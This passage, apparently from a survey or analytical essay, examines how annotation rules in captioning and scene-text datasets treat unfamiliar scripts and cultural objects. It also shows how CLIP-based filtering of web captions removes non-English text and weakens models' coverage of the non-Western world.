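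Karamolegkou and colleagues come closest to the problem of unread writing in their examples of photographs of money. The original captions identified American and Australian currency but not Japanese or Arabic currency. The annotators may have been able to read English but not Japanese or Arabic, or they may have handled dollars but never seen a dinar. Japanese and Jordanian notes carry some Latin lettering on one side, so it also matters which side the photograph shows. The researchers give examples rather than counts, and the examples are not enough to separate the two explanations.

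*JEEM* (Kadaoui, Atwany and colleagues, 2025) contains captions of 2,178 photographs from Jordan, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Morocco, written by native speakers of each country's dialect. Annotators from all four countries captioned 100 of the photographs, chosen because they showed distinctive places, dishes and objects. One shows Omani halwa, a Gulf dessert made with sugar, rose water and semolina. Only the Emirati annotator identified it. The Jordanian annotator mistook it for karawya, a dessert that looks much like it, and the Egyptian and Moroccan annotators described a chocolate dessert.

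All four could read and write Arabic. If the dessert had come in a box with its name on it, the Moroccan could have copied the name without knowing the dessert. Reading a script and recognising what a culture produces are therefore different abilities, and an annotator may have only one of them. An Arabic speaker recruited to annotate the images could read the writing on the Iron Man poster but might still not recognise the halwa.

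The annotators in this project also had more support than most. A team leader who was a native speaker of the same dialect reviewed every caption and could edit or reject it, and the instructions asked for details specific to the region. Three wrong descriptions of the halwa still passed review, perhaps because the reviewers in Jordan, Egypt and Morocco didn't know the dessert either. A reviewer with the same background as the annotator can fix clumsy sentences but probably has the same gaps in knowledge.

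*Why AI can describe an image but struggles to understand the culture* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the JEEM team works, retells the halwa story to illustrate how recognition depends on cultural familiarity. That reading is sensible, but it rests on one photograph and one annotator from each country. Kadaoui and colleagues describe it as a notable case from the 100 shared photographs and do not report how many of the others showed the same pattern.

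"Insider" is also a loose term. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), workshop participants who judged AI-generated pictures of their own cultures thought that outsiders would do the job worse, since an outsider might mistake a harmful stereotype for an accurate portrayal. But they also said that the relevant experience belongs to particular communities within a country, and many described customs they hadn't known about before the workshop. These are opinions about generated pictures, and nobody tested them. They are consistent with the street organ example, which two of five German annotators recognised and the other three apparently did not.

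### Noticing different things

The halwa captions differ because three of the annotators were wrong. Correct captions can also differ a lot, and the largest studies of caption language measure these differences. Two of those studies use Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 photographs from around the world with captions in 36 languages. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) analysed seven of the languages: English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) analysed 31.

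Ye and colleagues translated all the captions into English so that the same software could process them. The software broke each caption down into objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, "a brown dog on a sofa" contains two objects, one attribute and one relation. The researchers then grouped each photograph's captions into sets and combined the contents of each set, counting repeated items only once. They compared sets of captions originally written in one language with sets that mixed three languages.

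On average, a set of captions in one language mentioned 2.98 different objects and a set in three languages mentioned 4.35, an increase of 46.0 percent. For relations the increase was 66.1 percent, and for attributes 66.8 percent. The paper's text presents these numbers as the effect of adding French and Chinese captions to English ones, but its table shows that they are averages over all combinations of three languages. In the table, English, French and Chinese captions together mention about 43 percent more objects than English captions alone.

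These effects are large, but part of them may come from the number of annotators rather than from language. Berger and Ponti point out that only two annotators per language wrote the captions in Crossmodal-3600. A single-language set therefore comes from at most two people, while a set in three languages comes from three. Three people will usually mention more things than two, even if they all speak the same language.

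A smaller experiment by Ye and colleagues is less open to this objection. They asked ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan to describe the same 30 photographs. Adding Japanese captions to English ones yielded 8.4 percent more objects, 7.7 percent more relations and 6.5 percent more attributes than adding further English captions. The experiment covered only one pair of languages and 30 photographs, so it is not a direct check on the 46 percent. Still, its gains are far enough below 46 percent to suggest that individual differences account for a good part of that figure.

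The Japanese speakers tended to write more about the background. Where the English speakers described a cat lying on its back in a chair, the Japanese speakers also mentioned the owl on the cushion next to it. Overlooking something can also lead an annotator to write something false. For a photograph of suitcases beside some tables, one English speaker wrote that the luggage was "unattended". All three Japanese captions that Ye and colleagues print for this photograph mention a man sitting or waiting with the luggage. If he is there, the English speaker overlooked him and wrongly concluded that nobody was with the luggage. An annotator who misses a shop's sign can make the same kind of mistake by writing that the shop has no name.

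Berger and Ponti designed their study to measure what annotators mention, not whether they identify it correctly. They marked by hand which of 25 broad categories, such as animals, food, clothing and buildings, were present in each photograph, and discarded every mention of a category that wasn't there. They then calculated the share of captions that mention a category when it is in the photograph. The Moroccan annotator who took halwa for chocolate would therefore have counted as having mentioned food.

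When an animal was in the picture, 69 percent of captions mentioned it, averaged over the languages, and the figures for food and people were nearly as high. For bags, watches and jewellery, the figures were 11 percent or less. Captions in different languages varied most in how often they mentioned the sky, plants and mountains, which are usually in the background.

Speakers of languages from neighbouring regions were slightly more likely to mention the same things. Difference in captions had a correlation of 0.34 with geographical distance and 0.26 with distance between language families. Both correlations are statistically significant but weak, so where someone comes from leaves most of the variation unexplained.

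Berger and Ponti also compared English captions in COCO with original Japanese captions written by about 2,100 annotators. When clothing was visible, Japanese captions mentioned it about twice as often as English captions did. English captions mentioned buildings 1.4 times as often as Japanese ones. With so many annotators, the quirks of one or two people can't explain these gaps. But the two groups followed different instructions. The English speakers were told to skip unimportant details, and the Japanese speakers were told to describe only what was in the picture.

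Berger and Ponti compared descriptions of photographs from places where an annotator's language is spoken with descriptions of photographs from elsewhere. In most languages, people mentioned about as many things in the foreign photographs as in the local ones. The exceptions included Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai, whose speakers mentioned more in the local ones. So in most languages, people seem to find something to write even about unfamiliar surroundings, which agrees with the captions about the hoodie and the fountain. However, a count of things mentioned can't show whether they avoided anything.

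### From objects to writing

Writing comes up only incidentally in all this work, as with the Swarovski store behind the street organ and the banknotes in VizWiz. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues list things that captions in several languages added to the existing labels for a photograph of a train, including a number, a logo and an inscription, but a model seems to have written those captions. Berger and Ponti have a category for writing implements, such as pens and pencils, but none for signs or writing, so their results would be the same whether an annotator read out every sign in a photograph or none.

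It is still plausible that people describe writing they can't read the way they describe a street organ they don't recognise. The annotators come from the same pools, work at the same speed for the same few cents, and must submit a sentence whether or not they understand the picture. "A sign" is a safe general term like "vehicle", and "strange writing" is the same sort of label as "unusual looking". The poster writers had a different task, but they left the Arabic out or wrote that they didn't understand it, and caption writers respond in similar ways.

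There are also reasons to expect annotators to omit unfamiliar writing more often than unfamiliar objects. The street organ was the main subject of its photograph, while a shop sign is usually a detail that an annotator can leave out without anyone noticing. An unfamiliar object also gives annotators more to describe. The English speakers could report that the organ was yellow, wooden and on wheels, but someone who can't read a sign can say little more than that it is there.

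Confident errors might be less common with unfamiliar scripts, because people generally know when they can't read something, whereas the Dutch annotators who wrote "rugby" had no idea that they were mistaken. This would not prevent confident errors when one script resembles another, or when two languages share one. An annotator who recognises Arabic letters on an Urdu sign may feel as sure of "Arabic" as the Dutch annotators felt of "rugby". It also would not prevent them when people decide what a shop is from its decoration or the goods in its window.

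The instructions for Crossmodal-3600 allowed annotators to make reasonable assumptions that did not contradict the information in the image. An annotator who reads Georgian would break this rule by calling a pharmacy with a Georgian sign a bakery, because the sign identifies it as a pharmacy. An annotator who can't read the sign could make the same mistake in good faith.

The same dataset could provide a first measurement. For each of its 36 languages, it has 100 photographs from regions where that language is spoken, so some should contain clear signs in Thai, Arabic, Korean and other scripts. A researcher could count how often Thai and English annotators mention the writing in the Thai photographs and in photographs with English signs. If the English annotators mentioned it less often than the Thai annotators only in the Thai photographs, the script or the language would be a likelier cause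 than a general lack of interest in signs. Testing whether Thai annotators mention English signs less often would be less informative, because all the annotators had to be able to read English. And with two annotators per language, any difference could reflect one person's habits.

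## Transcription rules that treat unread text as illegible

Unlike caption writers, transcribers have to enter something for a sign they can't read. In some of the largest OCR datasets, a sharp word in an unfamiliar script can get the same label as a blurred one, and one dataset's rules require this.

### How workers labelled the writing in COCO

Scene text is writing that appears in a photograph. People who build scene-text datasets generally divide the work into finding the writing, classifying it, transcribing it and checking the result. *COCO-Text* (Veit, Matera and colleagues, 2016) applied this process to the photographs in COCO. Mechanical Turk workers spent more than 1,500 hours on the work and labelled 173,589 regions of text in 63,686 images.

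Suppose one of the photographs shows a street in Bangkok, with a large, sharp sign that reads ร้านยา, Thai for "pharmacy". To find text, Veit and colleagues used three OCR programs to propose regions and had workers draw boxes around whatever the programs had missed, which made up about 80 percent of the regions in the dataset. They then showed every proposed region to three workers and discarded it if a majority thought it wasn't text. If two of the three took the Thai letters for decoration, the sign would be dropped from the dataset, and nobody could later tell that it had been a candidate.

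The second job was to classify what remained. Workers looked at a grid of cropped regions and picked out the legible ones. Veit and colleagues ran this three times, removing the regions already picked before each new round, so one worker's pick was enough for a region to be labeled legible. They explain legibility as whether the text can be read, but don't say by whom. A worker who takes this to mean "sharp enough to read" would pick the Thai sign, but one who takes it to mean "I can read it" would not. If half of the workers understand it the first way and they choose independently, the chance that all three pass over the sign is one in eight. If only a fifth do, the chance is about one in two.

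Workers then voted on the script, but only for text that someone had picked as legible. If all three had passed over the Thai sign, it would be marked "illegible" and have no script label.

Veit and colleagues labelled all text in western script "English", including a little German, French and Spanish, and everything else "not English". They had first meant to sort the text by language, but gave this up because almost all of it was English and because the language of a name, such as a restaurant's, is often unclear.

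Transcription took three rounds. In the first, workers checked what the OCR programs had read, and in the other two they typed the text themselves while other workers voted on whether it was correct. Anyone who couldn't read a region could flag it as illegible. Regions still flagged or wrongly transcribed after the third round got the label "illegible".

The transcriptions cover only western script, but Veit and colleagues don't say whether regions that workers had voted "not English" were skipped at the transcription stage. If they were skipped, a Thai sign that one worker had marked as legible would correctly end up labelled legible and not English, with no transcription. Otherwise, a worker who knew no Thai would have followed the instructions by flagging the sign, and it would have ended up labelled illegible.

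So the rules plainly allow one way for a clear Thai sign to be labeled "illegible", and perhaps a second. How often this happened is unknown. About 69,000 regions, or 39.7 percent of the total, have the label, and most of them are probably tiny or blurred, since the people who took these photographs weren't aiming at the text.

### What the accuracy checks could detect

Veit and colleagues checked the workers' annotations against those that some of the paper's co-authors made for 1,000 random images. Among the regions that the workers had found, the script labels were 99 percent accurate and the legibility labels 87 percent. The high accuracy of the script labels does not necessarily rule out serious trouble with unfamiliar scripts.

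Nearly all the legible text in COCO is in western script, so 99 percent accuracy on script labels doesn't show that workers can recognize other scripts. If 1 percent of the legible text were in other scripts, a worker who called everything "English" without looking would also be 99 percent accurate. A Thai sign labeled "illegible" has no script label to check, so it presumably didn't count towards the figure.

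The legibility check could have caught the sign only if the co-authors judged it legible. Veit and colleagues don't report which scripts they could read. If a co-author who knew no Thai also called the sign illegible, the workers' label would have counted as correct.

Even if the co-authors labelled every such sign as legible, the workers' errors would be hard to notice. The dataset averages 2.73 regions per image, so 1,000 images should contain about 2,700. At 87 percent accuracy, the workers and the co-authors disagreed on roughly 350 of them. If one region in a hundred were in a non-Latin script (a rate assumed here for illustration), the sample would contain 27, and mislabelling them all would lower the accuracy by one percentage point.

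Veit and colleagues report that, on borderline text, the workers tended towards "illegible" and the co-authors slightly towards "legible". This could be because workers rejected clear text they couldn't read, or because they were less patient with small print. Legibility accuracy for the non-Latin regions alone would help to decide between these explanations, if someone who knew the scripts had checked the labels.

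### Four other sets of rules

In COCO-Text the confusion depends on how workers understood a word, but in *TextOCR* (Singh, Pang and colleagues, 2021) it is part of the written rules. Annotators outlined every word in 28,134 photographs, and the software displayed each cropped word beside a text box, according to the *TextOCR* supplement. Annotators transcribed only words in Latin letters and entered a full stop for any word that was illegible or in another script.

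Nearly a third of the dataset's outlined words (416,995 of 1,320,064) have no transcription. The paper attributes this to "illegibility or language" without saying how many words fall under each. The dataset seems to include some non-Latin writing, since the title of one sample photograph in the supplement mentions an original in Hebrew, but the labels don't show how many words are in Hebrew, Arabic or Thai.

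In *Open Images V5 Text Annotation and Yet Another Mask Text Spotter*, Krylov, Nosov and Sovrasov (2021) had annotators outline only English letters and numbers, leaving out other scripts. The annotators outlined about 2.6 million pieces of text in 207,790 photographs and skipped photographs that had no English letters or numbers. Each outline is labeled legible or illegible, so Arabic text, which has no outline, can't be labeled illegible. The annotations for a street with signs in English and Arabic therefore look like those for a street with signs only in English. A program that learns to find text from these outlines would ordinarily treat the Arabic as background.

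HierText, introduced in *Towards End-to-End Unified Scene Text Detection and Layout Analysis* (Long, Qin and colleagues, 2022), takes a third approach. It contains 11,639 photographs with an average of more than 100 words each, and its annotators transcribed every legible word, whatever its language. That is a much better rule, but it applied to little non-English text. Before annotation, Long and colleagues ran an OCR engine over the photographs and dropped those in which most of the text wasn't English. They also dropped photographs that the engine read with low confidence, which may have removed some with scripts it handled badly. They don't report which languages the annotators knew, and an annotator who can't read Arabic may consider it illegible and skip it.

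Nayef, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *ICDAR2019 Robust Reading Challenge on Multi-lingual Scene Text Detection and Recognition*, set out to cover several scripts from the start. Their dataset, usually called MLT-2019, has 20,000 photographs with text in ten languages, at least 2,000 photographs for each. Every readable word has a transcription and a script label, so Persian or Urdu writing would presumably count as Arabic script, which is right. (The labels aren't flawless, though. The list of languages includes Devanagari, which is a script, and the list of scripts includes Hindi, which is a language.)

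MLT-2019 also labels text that annotators couldn't read as "don't care", and the organisers ignore these regions when scoring competitors. Nayef and colleagues define the label by the state of the image, as text the annotators couldn't read because of low resolution or some other distortion. They mention that the script of a "don't care" word may be recognisable. For example, people can often tell that a distant sign is in Korean without being able to make out a single syllable.

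This is close to the distinction between illegible and unread text, and it works because the dataset covers a fixed list of scripts that the organisers planned for. Thai and Georgian aren't on the list. If a Thai restaurant's sign appears in the background of a photograph from Tokyo, no script label fits it and the published rules don't cover it. An annotator in a hurry might well choose "don't care".

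### One street sign under five rules

A green street sign in an Arab city gives the name of the street twice. The upper line is شارع الزهور, "Flowers Street", and the lower line is "Al Zuhour Street", the same name in Latin letters. The lines are equally large and sharp. The table gives the labels that annotators who don't know Arabic would produce under each set of rules.

| Dataset | شارع الزهور | Al Zuhour Street |
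|---|---|---|
| COCO-Text | "Illegible", or "legible" and "not English" with no transcription | Transcribed, with the label "English" |
| TextOCR | A full stop for each word | Transcribed |
| Open Images V5 Text | No outline | Transcribed |
| HierText | Should be transcribed, but only a reader of Arabic could do it | Transcribed |
| MLT-2019 | Should be transcribed, with the label "Arabic" | Transcribed, with the label "Latin" |

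The HierText row applies only if the OCR engine classifies the photograph as mainly English. If Arabic shop signs line the street, it probably won't, and the photograph is left out of the dataset. In the MLT-2019 row, the annotators need help with the upper line. Marking it "don't care" would break the rule, since nothing is wrong with the image.

The COCO-Text label for the lower line, English, is also odd, because "Al Zuhour" is Arabic in Latin letters. This shows why Veit and colleagues found names so hard to sort. Transcribing the lower line gives the sound of the name, but only someone who knows Arabic would learn from either line that the street is named after flowers.

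The differences would be larger if the sign were only in Arabic. Krylov and colleagues' annotators would skip the photograph unless it had Latin writing elsewhere, Long and colleagues' filter would probably remove it, and the sign would appear in TextOCR as two full stops.

### Questions and captions about the writing

For two other datasets, annotators had to use the writing in a photograph rather than copy it. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextVQA, for which workers wrote 45,336 questions about 28,408 photographs. The instructions quoted in the paper required workers to make sure that "answering the question requires reading of the text in the image", allowed answers that people had to infer or paraphrase, and included no rule about text in other languages.

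Ten people then either answered each question or marked it as unanswerable. The example given for unanswerable is a question that involves speculating about what the text means. A question was removed if most of them marked it this way or in a similar way. A worker who knew Arabic could have asked what the upper line of the street sign means, since the quoted instructions don't forbid it. But if most of the ten people couldn't read Arabic, they would reasonably have marked the question as unanswerable, and it would have been removed along with the bad ones.

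For *TextCaps*, Sidorov, Hu and colleagues (2020) used the same photographs and asked for one-sentence captions that depend on reading the text. They estimate that only 2.7 percent of the ordinary captions in COCO include any of the text in the picture.

For TextCaps, five evaluators voted on each caption. Captions had to require reading, be true of the image, consist of one grammatical sentence and avoid subjective language. Again there is no stated rule on other languages, but the vote would have favoured whatever most evaluators could read. "A green sign reads Al Zuhour Street" is easy to approve. "A green sign marks Flowers Street" is equally true and requires more reading, but it could lose the vote because evaluators who don't know Arabic can't tell that it is true.

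This is a prediction from the procedure, and Sidorov and colleagues report no such case. They did explicitly exclude other scripts in one experiment, which used human transcriptions of the photographs to test how much better a model would do with perfect OCR. The supplement to *TextCaps* says these transcriptions left out non-Latin and non-English characters, so a model in that experiment would have received the lower line of the street sign and nothing from the upper one.

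### Why the rules look like this

One good reason to transcribe only one script is money. Veit and colleagues wanted to annotate all the text in COCO on a reasonable budget, and English speakers could handle nearly all of it. To transcribe the rest, they would have had to recruit and test separate groups of readers for Thai, Arabic, Korean and a dozen other scripts, some for only a handful of signs.

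It is also fair for a dataset to have a scope, and none of these teams hid theirs. The *TextOCR* paper includes the rule about the full stop, and someone building a program to read English has no use for Hebrew transcriptions. A wrong transcription would also be worse than none, and workers who tried to copy Thai letters by eye, without a Thai keyboard or any idea which strokes matter, would produce a lot of nonsense.

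All of this justifies leaving the Arabic untranscribed, but not recording it in the same way as a blur. An annotator who enters a full stop for a sharp Arabic word has usually seen that it isn't in Latin letters, but the dataset doesn't include that observation. Annotators could have recorded it with a second symbol, without knowing any Arabic.

This loss makes the dataset harder to extend. A team that hired Arabic readers to complete TextOCR would first have to find the Arabic among 416,995 untranscribed words, many of which no one can read. Software that recognises scripts could narrow the search, but it would have the most trouble with small or worn signs, where a note from the original annotator would have been most useful.

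Because of the merged label, counting the untranscribed words in TextOCR also overestimates how blurred its images are, and counting the "illegible" regions in COCO-Text may do the same.

Open Images V5 Text avoids this mistake but makes another by keeping no record of the other writing. The full stop in TextOCR works better for finding writing, because the outline around the Arabic word remains and a program can learn from it that Arabic letters are text.

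### The datasets of 2026

Researchers still use some of these datasets as points of reference. *SEA-Vision* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own test with TextVQA and MLT-2019, among others, and *JaWildText* (Maeda and Okazaki, 2026) discusses the MLT competitions as earlier attempts to go beyond English. These references don't show that developers train current models on the older datasets.

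Yue and colleagues test how well models understand documents and scene text in eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese. For the scene text they collected photographs with legible writing, translated the writing with software and painted it back into the picture in a matching typeface. A model wrote questions about the results. Human annotators then removed questions that nobody could answer from the picture and checked that every name and number in the rest agreed with the visible text, and the team describes this stage as verification by native speakers. For the Khmer questions, then, the checking fell to people who know Khmer, which is a real change from asking whichever workers were available. (Current models still do far worse on Khmer than on English.)

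Text outside the eleven languages is treated no better than before. For the documents, Yue and colleagues dropped any page that had more than two languages or a language not on their list. They would have removed a page in Arabic and English, for example, before a human saw it. They didn't need a label for unread text because they tried to keep such text out.

Maeda and Okazaki went further in matching the readers to the writing. Workers from an agency in Japan took the photographs there, including 745 of signboards, posters, packages and other dense text. One annotator transcribed each photograph, a second checked the transcription, and native Japanese speakers wrote the questions. The dataset still contains many characters that an educated reader might not know, since 881 of its kanji, the characters that Japanese borrowed from Chinese, are not among the 2,136 on the government's list for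 daily use.

Maeda and Okazaki's rules for missing text are also more careful than the older ones. If a shop receipt has no address, the annotator enters "null", so that a model gets credit for detecting that the address is missing. If the writer abandoned a handwritten character partway through, the annotator enters an empty square. They describe no symbol for a character that is complete and clear but that the annotator doesn't recognise.

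## How filters remove captions in other languages

The largest collections of training captions use alt text from the web rather than descriptions by paid annotators. The owner of a pharmacy in Tbilisi can read its sign, აფთიაქი, but would probably write the alt text in Georgian. Developers commonly clean web data with filters that remove non-English captions far more often than English ones.

As those captions disappear, a larger share of the remaining descriptions of Georgian streets comes from people writing in English, including tourists who can't read the signs. This is an inference, because studies of filtering record a caption's language but not whether its writer could read the signs, and some Georgians also write alt text in English. Outsiders do seem to take many of the photographs, however. After looking through Crossmodal-3600, a set with captions in 36 languages, Pouget, Beyer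 and colleagues (2024) concluded in *No Filter* that tourists probably took most of its photographs of non-Western countries.

### How a CLIP filter works

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. In outline, the procedure was:

1. Collect images that have alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
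2. Remove obvious junk, such as texts under five characters and images under five kilobytes.
3. Run each image and its text through CLIP, which turns each of them into a list of numbers called an embedding.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
5. Keep the pair if the similarity is above a cut-off.

The last step removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion pairs. If x is the embedding of the image and y that of the text, the formula is:

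similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top part is the sum of each number in x multiplied by the number in the same position in y. The bottom part is the length of x times the length of y, so the similarity depends only on how closely x and y point in the same direction. The maximum is 1, but cut-offs are usually below 0.3.

Suppose a photograph of a shop in Amman, with a sign reading صيدلية ("pharmacy"), appears on two web pages. The alt text on the pharmacy's own page is واجهة صيدلية في عمّان ("the front of a pharmacy in Amman"), and on a travel blog it is "An old street with some shops". This invented example uses embeddings of three numbers, though real ones contain hundreds.

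| Item | Embedding | Length | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | – |
| "An old street with some shops" | (2, 3, 6) | 7 | 2/7, or about 0.29 |
| واجهة صيدلية في عمّان | (1, 4, 8) | 9 | 1/9, or about 0.11 |

With a cut-off of 0.28, the vague English caption stays in the dataset and the accurate Arabic one does not.

This happens because OpenAI trained the original CLIP model on English captions. It had many chances to learn which pictures match "shops", but hardly any to learn which match صيدلية ("pharmacy"). The model still produces an embedding for the Arabic word, but its direction has little to do with what the word means.

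*Babel-ImageNet* (2023) tests whether models can match photographs to the names of objects in many languages. One of OpenAI's CLIP models got 0.5 percent right in Persian, 0.3 percent in Hebrew and 0.8 percent in Bulgarian, but 16 percent in Indonesian. Indonesian isn't related to English, but it uses Latin letters and has borrowed many European words. The model scored 7.3 percent in Azerbaijani, now mostly written in Latin letters, and 0.5 percent in Kazakh, a related language mostly written in Cyrillic. So the script of a caption seems to matter as well as its language, although the scores are only roughly comparable because the lists of names differ between languages.

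mSigLIP, a similar encoder trained on captions in many languages, did much better in Persian and Hebrew, scoring 52 percent and 49 percent. It scored only 10 percent in Lao, however, so a multilingual model does not necessarily handle every script well.

### Which captions pass

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured what a CLIP filter removes. They used data from DataComp, a benchmark in which researchers compete to pick the best training data from a fixed pool of image-caption pairs from the web. Like DataComp's creators, they kept the 30 percent of 12.8 million pairs with the highest CLIP similarity between image and caption. They then ran language-detection software on 100,000 randomly chosen captions.

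English made up 35.5 percent of the captions before filtering. The pass rate was 48 percent for English captions and 30 percent overall, which implies that only about 20 percent of the other captions passed and that English rose to about 57 percent of what was left. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese were among the languages with the next highest pass rates. Hong and colleagues describe this as a bias towards Western languages and suggest that similarity to English may explain it. All six languages also use the Latin alphabet, so the pattern is also consistent with an effect of script.

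Languages rarer in the pool tended to have lower pass rates, so filtering reduced their share further. Among web domains with at least 10,000 pairs, those with the highest pass rates belonged mainly to Western countries and those with the lowest mainly to non-Western ones. When Hong and colleagues considered only English captions, the regional gaps were smaller and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Caption language therefore seems to explain much of the regional difference, but not all of it.

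Pass rates alone don't prove that the encoder is at fault, because English-language sites may have better alt text, a possibility that Hong and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. The *Babel-ImageNet* scores still make the encoder a likely cause, since a model that can't recognise the Hebrew words for common objects can hardly judge Hebrew alt text.

Hong and colleagues argue that LAION-2B-multi, the part of LAION-5B in languages other than English, also overrepresents Western languages because it was filtered with a CLIP model trained on English text. But they did not measure that dataset, and Schuhmann and colleagues report that they filtered these captions with a multilingual version of CLIP, using a cut-off of 0.26 instead of 0.28. The most common languages in the result are Russian, French, German, Spanish and Chinese, which may be due as much to how common these languages are on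 the web as to the filter.

The multilingual version of CLIP may still have passed on some of the original's weaknesses. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaCLIP 2* that its makers kept the English CLIP's image encoder and trained only a new text encoder. Hong and colleagues could be right about LAION-2B-multi, but checking would require comparing its languages before and after filtering.

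### Writing inside the photograph

All these pass rates are based on the language of the caption, which may differ from the language of the writing in the picture. A photograph of a street full of Georgian signs can have an English caption, and a photograph of Times Square can have a Georgian one.

Pictures captioned in other languages and pictures showing text in those languages presumably overlap a good deal. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) trained software to tell from the image alone whether a web picture had an English caption. It was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and some of the pictures that were easiest to classify contained logos or text that hinted at the language. So a filter that removes Georgian captions probably also removes many photographs of Georgian signs,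 but none of these studies counts them.

A CLIP filter may also respond to the text on a sign. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) inspected 500 image-caption pairs from LAION and found that in about 40 percent of them, the picture contained text that matched the caption. In about half of those, as with many book covers, only the text matched. These pairs had passed a CLIP filter, which suggests that CLIP can read some English in pictures and gives matching captions a higher score. If so, a photograph captioned "a pharmacy in Tbilisi" would be more likely to pass if its sign read "PHARMACY" than if it read აფთიაქი.

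Maini and colleagues wanted fewer such pairs because they wanted models to learn what things look like, not just to match letters. Their method, T-MARS, first finds the text in an image and paints over it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. It then recomputes the CLIP similarity and drops the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. The remaining pairs keep their original images.

They report no results by script. They write that their approach does not introduce any group bias, but they do not test this, and their main experiments used a collection from which LAION had already removed non-English captions. In principle the method should treat scripts roughly equally, because the text detector only has to find writing, not read it. If it missed some Georgian letters, they would stay in the picture, but CLIP could probably extract little from them anyway.

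Another drawback is that the method would tend to favor captions that leave out a sign over captions that depend on reading it, whatever the script. In the Tbilisi photograph, only the sign identifies the shop. Once the sign is painted over, "a pharmacy in Tbilisi" should lose much of its similarity to the image, while "a woman in a red coat walks down a city street" should lose almost none.

An older method that Maini and colleagues use for comparison does depend on the script. It runs OCR on the image and removes the pair if five characters in a row match the caption. An English caption can't match Georgian letters, so the filter would keep the photograph of the Georgian pharmacy but remove one of a pharmacy whose English sign matched the caption. Even with a Georgian caption, OCR would have to read Georgian to find the match, and Maini and colleagues found that it often failed on the kind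 of web images they tested. The filter would therefore keep some photographs because OCR reads their script poorly, an effect nobody designed it to have.

### What filtering gains and what it costs

Web text is bad enough that developers have good reason to filter it. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1 percent of images had no alt text and 10.9 percent of those with alt text had something useless, such as "blank". Maini and colleagues report that a model trained on an unfiltered DataComp pool of 128 million image-text pairs recognised 17.6 percent of the objects in ImageNet, a standard test. Filtering the pool with CLIP raised the figure to 27.3 percent, and filtering it with T-MARS raised it to 33.0 percent.

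Gains like these explain why the practice spread. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) calls scoring pairs with an existing model a particularly effective strategy. Most filters on DataComp now keep only the top 15 to 20 percent of pairs, according to *Filter Like You Test* (2025). But ImageNet consists mostly of photographs from a few Western countries, so a filter that does well on it may do badly elsewhere.

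Pouget and colleagues tested this by training some models only on images with English captions and others on images with captions in any language. Each model saw 10 billion image-caption pairs. In one version of the multilingual data, software translated the captions into English, so that models trained on it would differ from the English-only models in whose pictures and captions they learned from, but not in language.

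| Test | English captions only | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO photograph | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, much as an American annotator mistook the Luxor Obelisk for the Washington Monument. It also did worse on photographs from poor households. The gap between the lowest and highest income groups was 32.5 percentage points, compared with 27.4 for the model trained on translated captions.

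These gains came with lower scores on ImageNet and COCO, but changing the order of training can reduce the drop. When Pouget and colleagues trained a model on the translated captions for the first five-sixths of training and on English captions for the last sixth, it scored 70.3 percent on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only model. It scored 45.9 percent on landmarks, which keeps only about a third of the improvement there.

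Translating captions into English is also more promising for unread signs than translating English captions into Arabic, the approach mentioned earlier. If a Georgian wrote "pharmacy" in a Georgian caption, a decent translation keeps the word.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that captions need to be translated before they are filtered. They translated the captions of 128 million DataComp pairs into English and filtered the pairs again. Before translation, English captions dominated the filtered set, although they made up only about a third of the pool. After translation, captions originally in other languages were the majority, and only about two-thirds of the selected images were the same. The images had not changed, so the filter must have been rejecting many of these pairs because of the language of their captions.

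A model trained on the new selection scored 32.9 percent on ImageNet, compared with 31.6 percent for one trained on the old selection. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the old selection but translated its captions, the score fell to 30.4 percent. The improvement therefore came from selecting different pairs, and it outweighed the harm from clumsy translation. In a comparison that kept the top 30 percent of pairs in each case, the new selection improved recognition of everyday objects in every region, by 5.5 percentage points for Africa and 4.2 on average.

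Nguyen and colleagues found that adding captions from other languages improved results on ImageNet, while Pouget and colleagues found that it made them worse. The difference may be due to how much English data was available. The best English-only selection in Nguyen and colleagues' pool had just 16 million pairs, so the model trained on each one about eight times, and new pictures with captions from any language were valuable. Pouget and colleagues drew on a far larger collection, where adding other languages mainly reduced the amount of English the model trained on.

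A multilingual filter doesn't solve the whole problem. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared three training sets of 5 billion pairs each: one filtered with CLIP, one filtered with a classifier trained on multilingual web data, and one drawn at random from English pairs. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on Western-centred tests, but both filtered sets gave worse results than the random set on tests of cultural diversity. The CLIP-filtered and random sets were both in English, so the loss can't come only from discarding other languages. Something about how these filters score matches between images and captions also works against less familiar places and things.

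These tests show that filtering by language makes models worse at recognising much of the world outside the West. A similar effect on reading signs is therefore plausible, though none of these tests measured it.

### Pipelines since 2025

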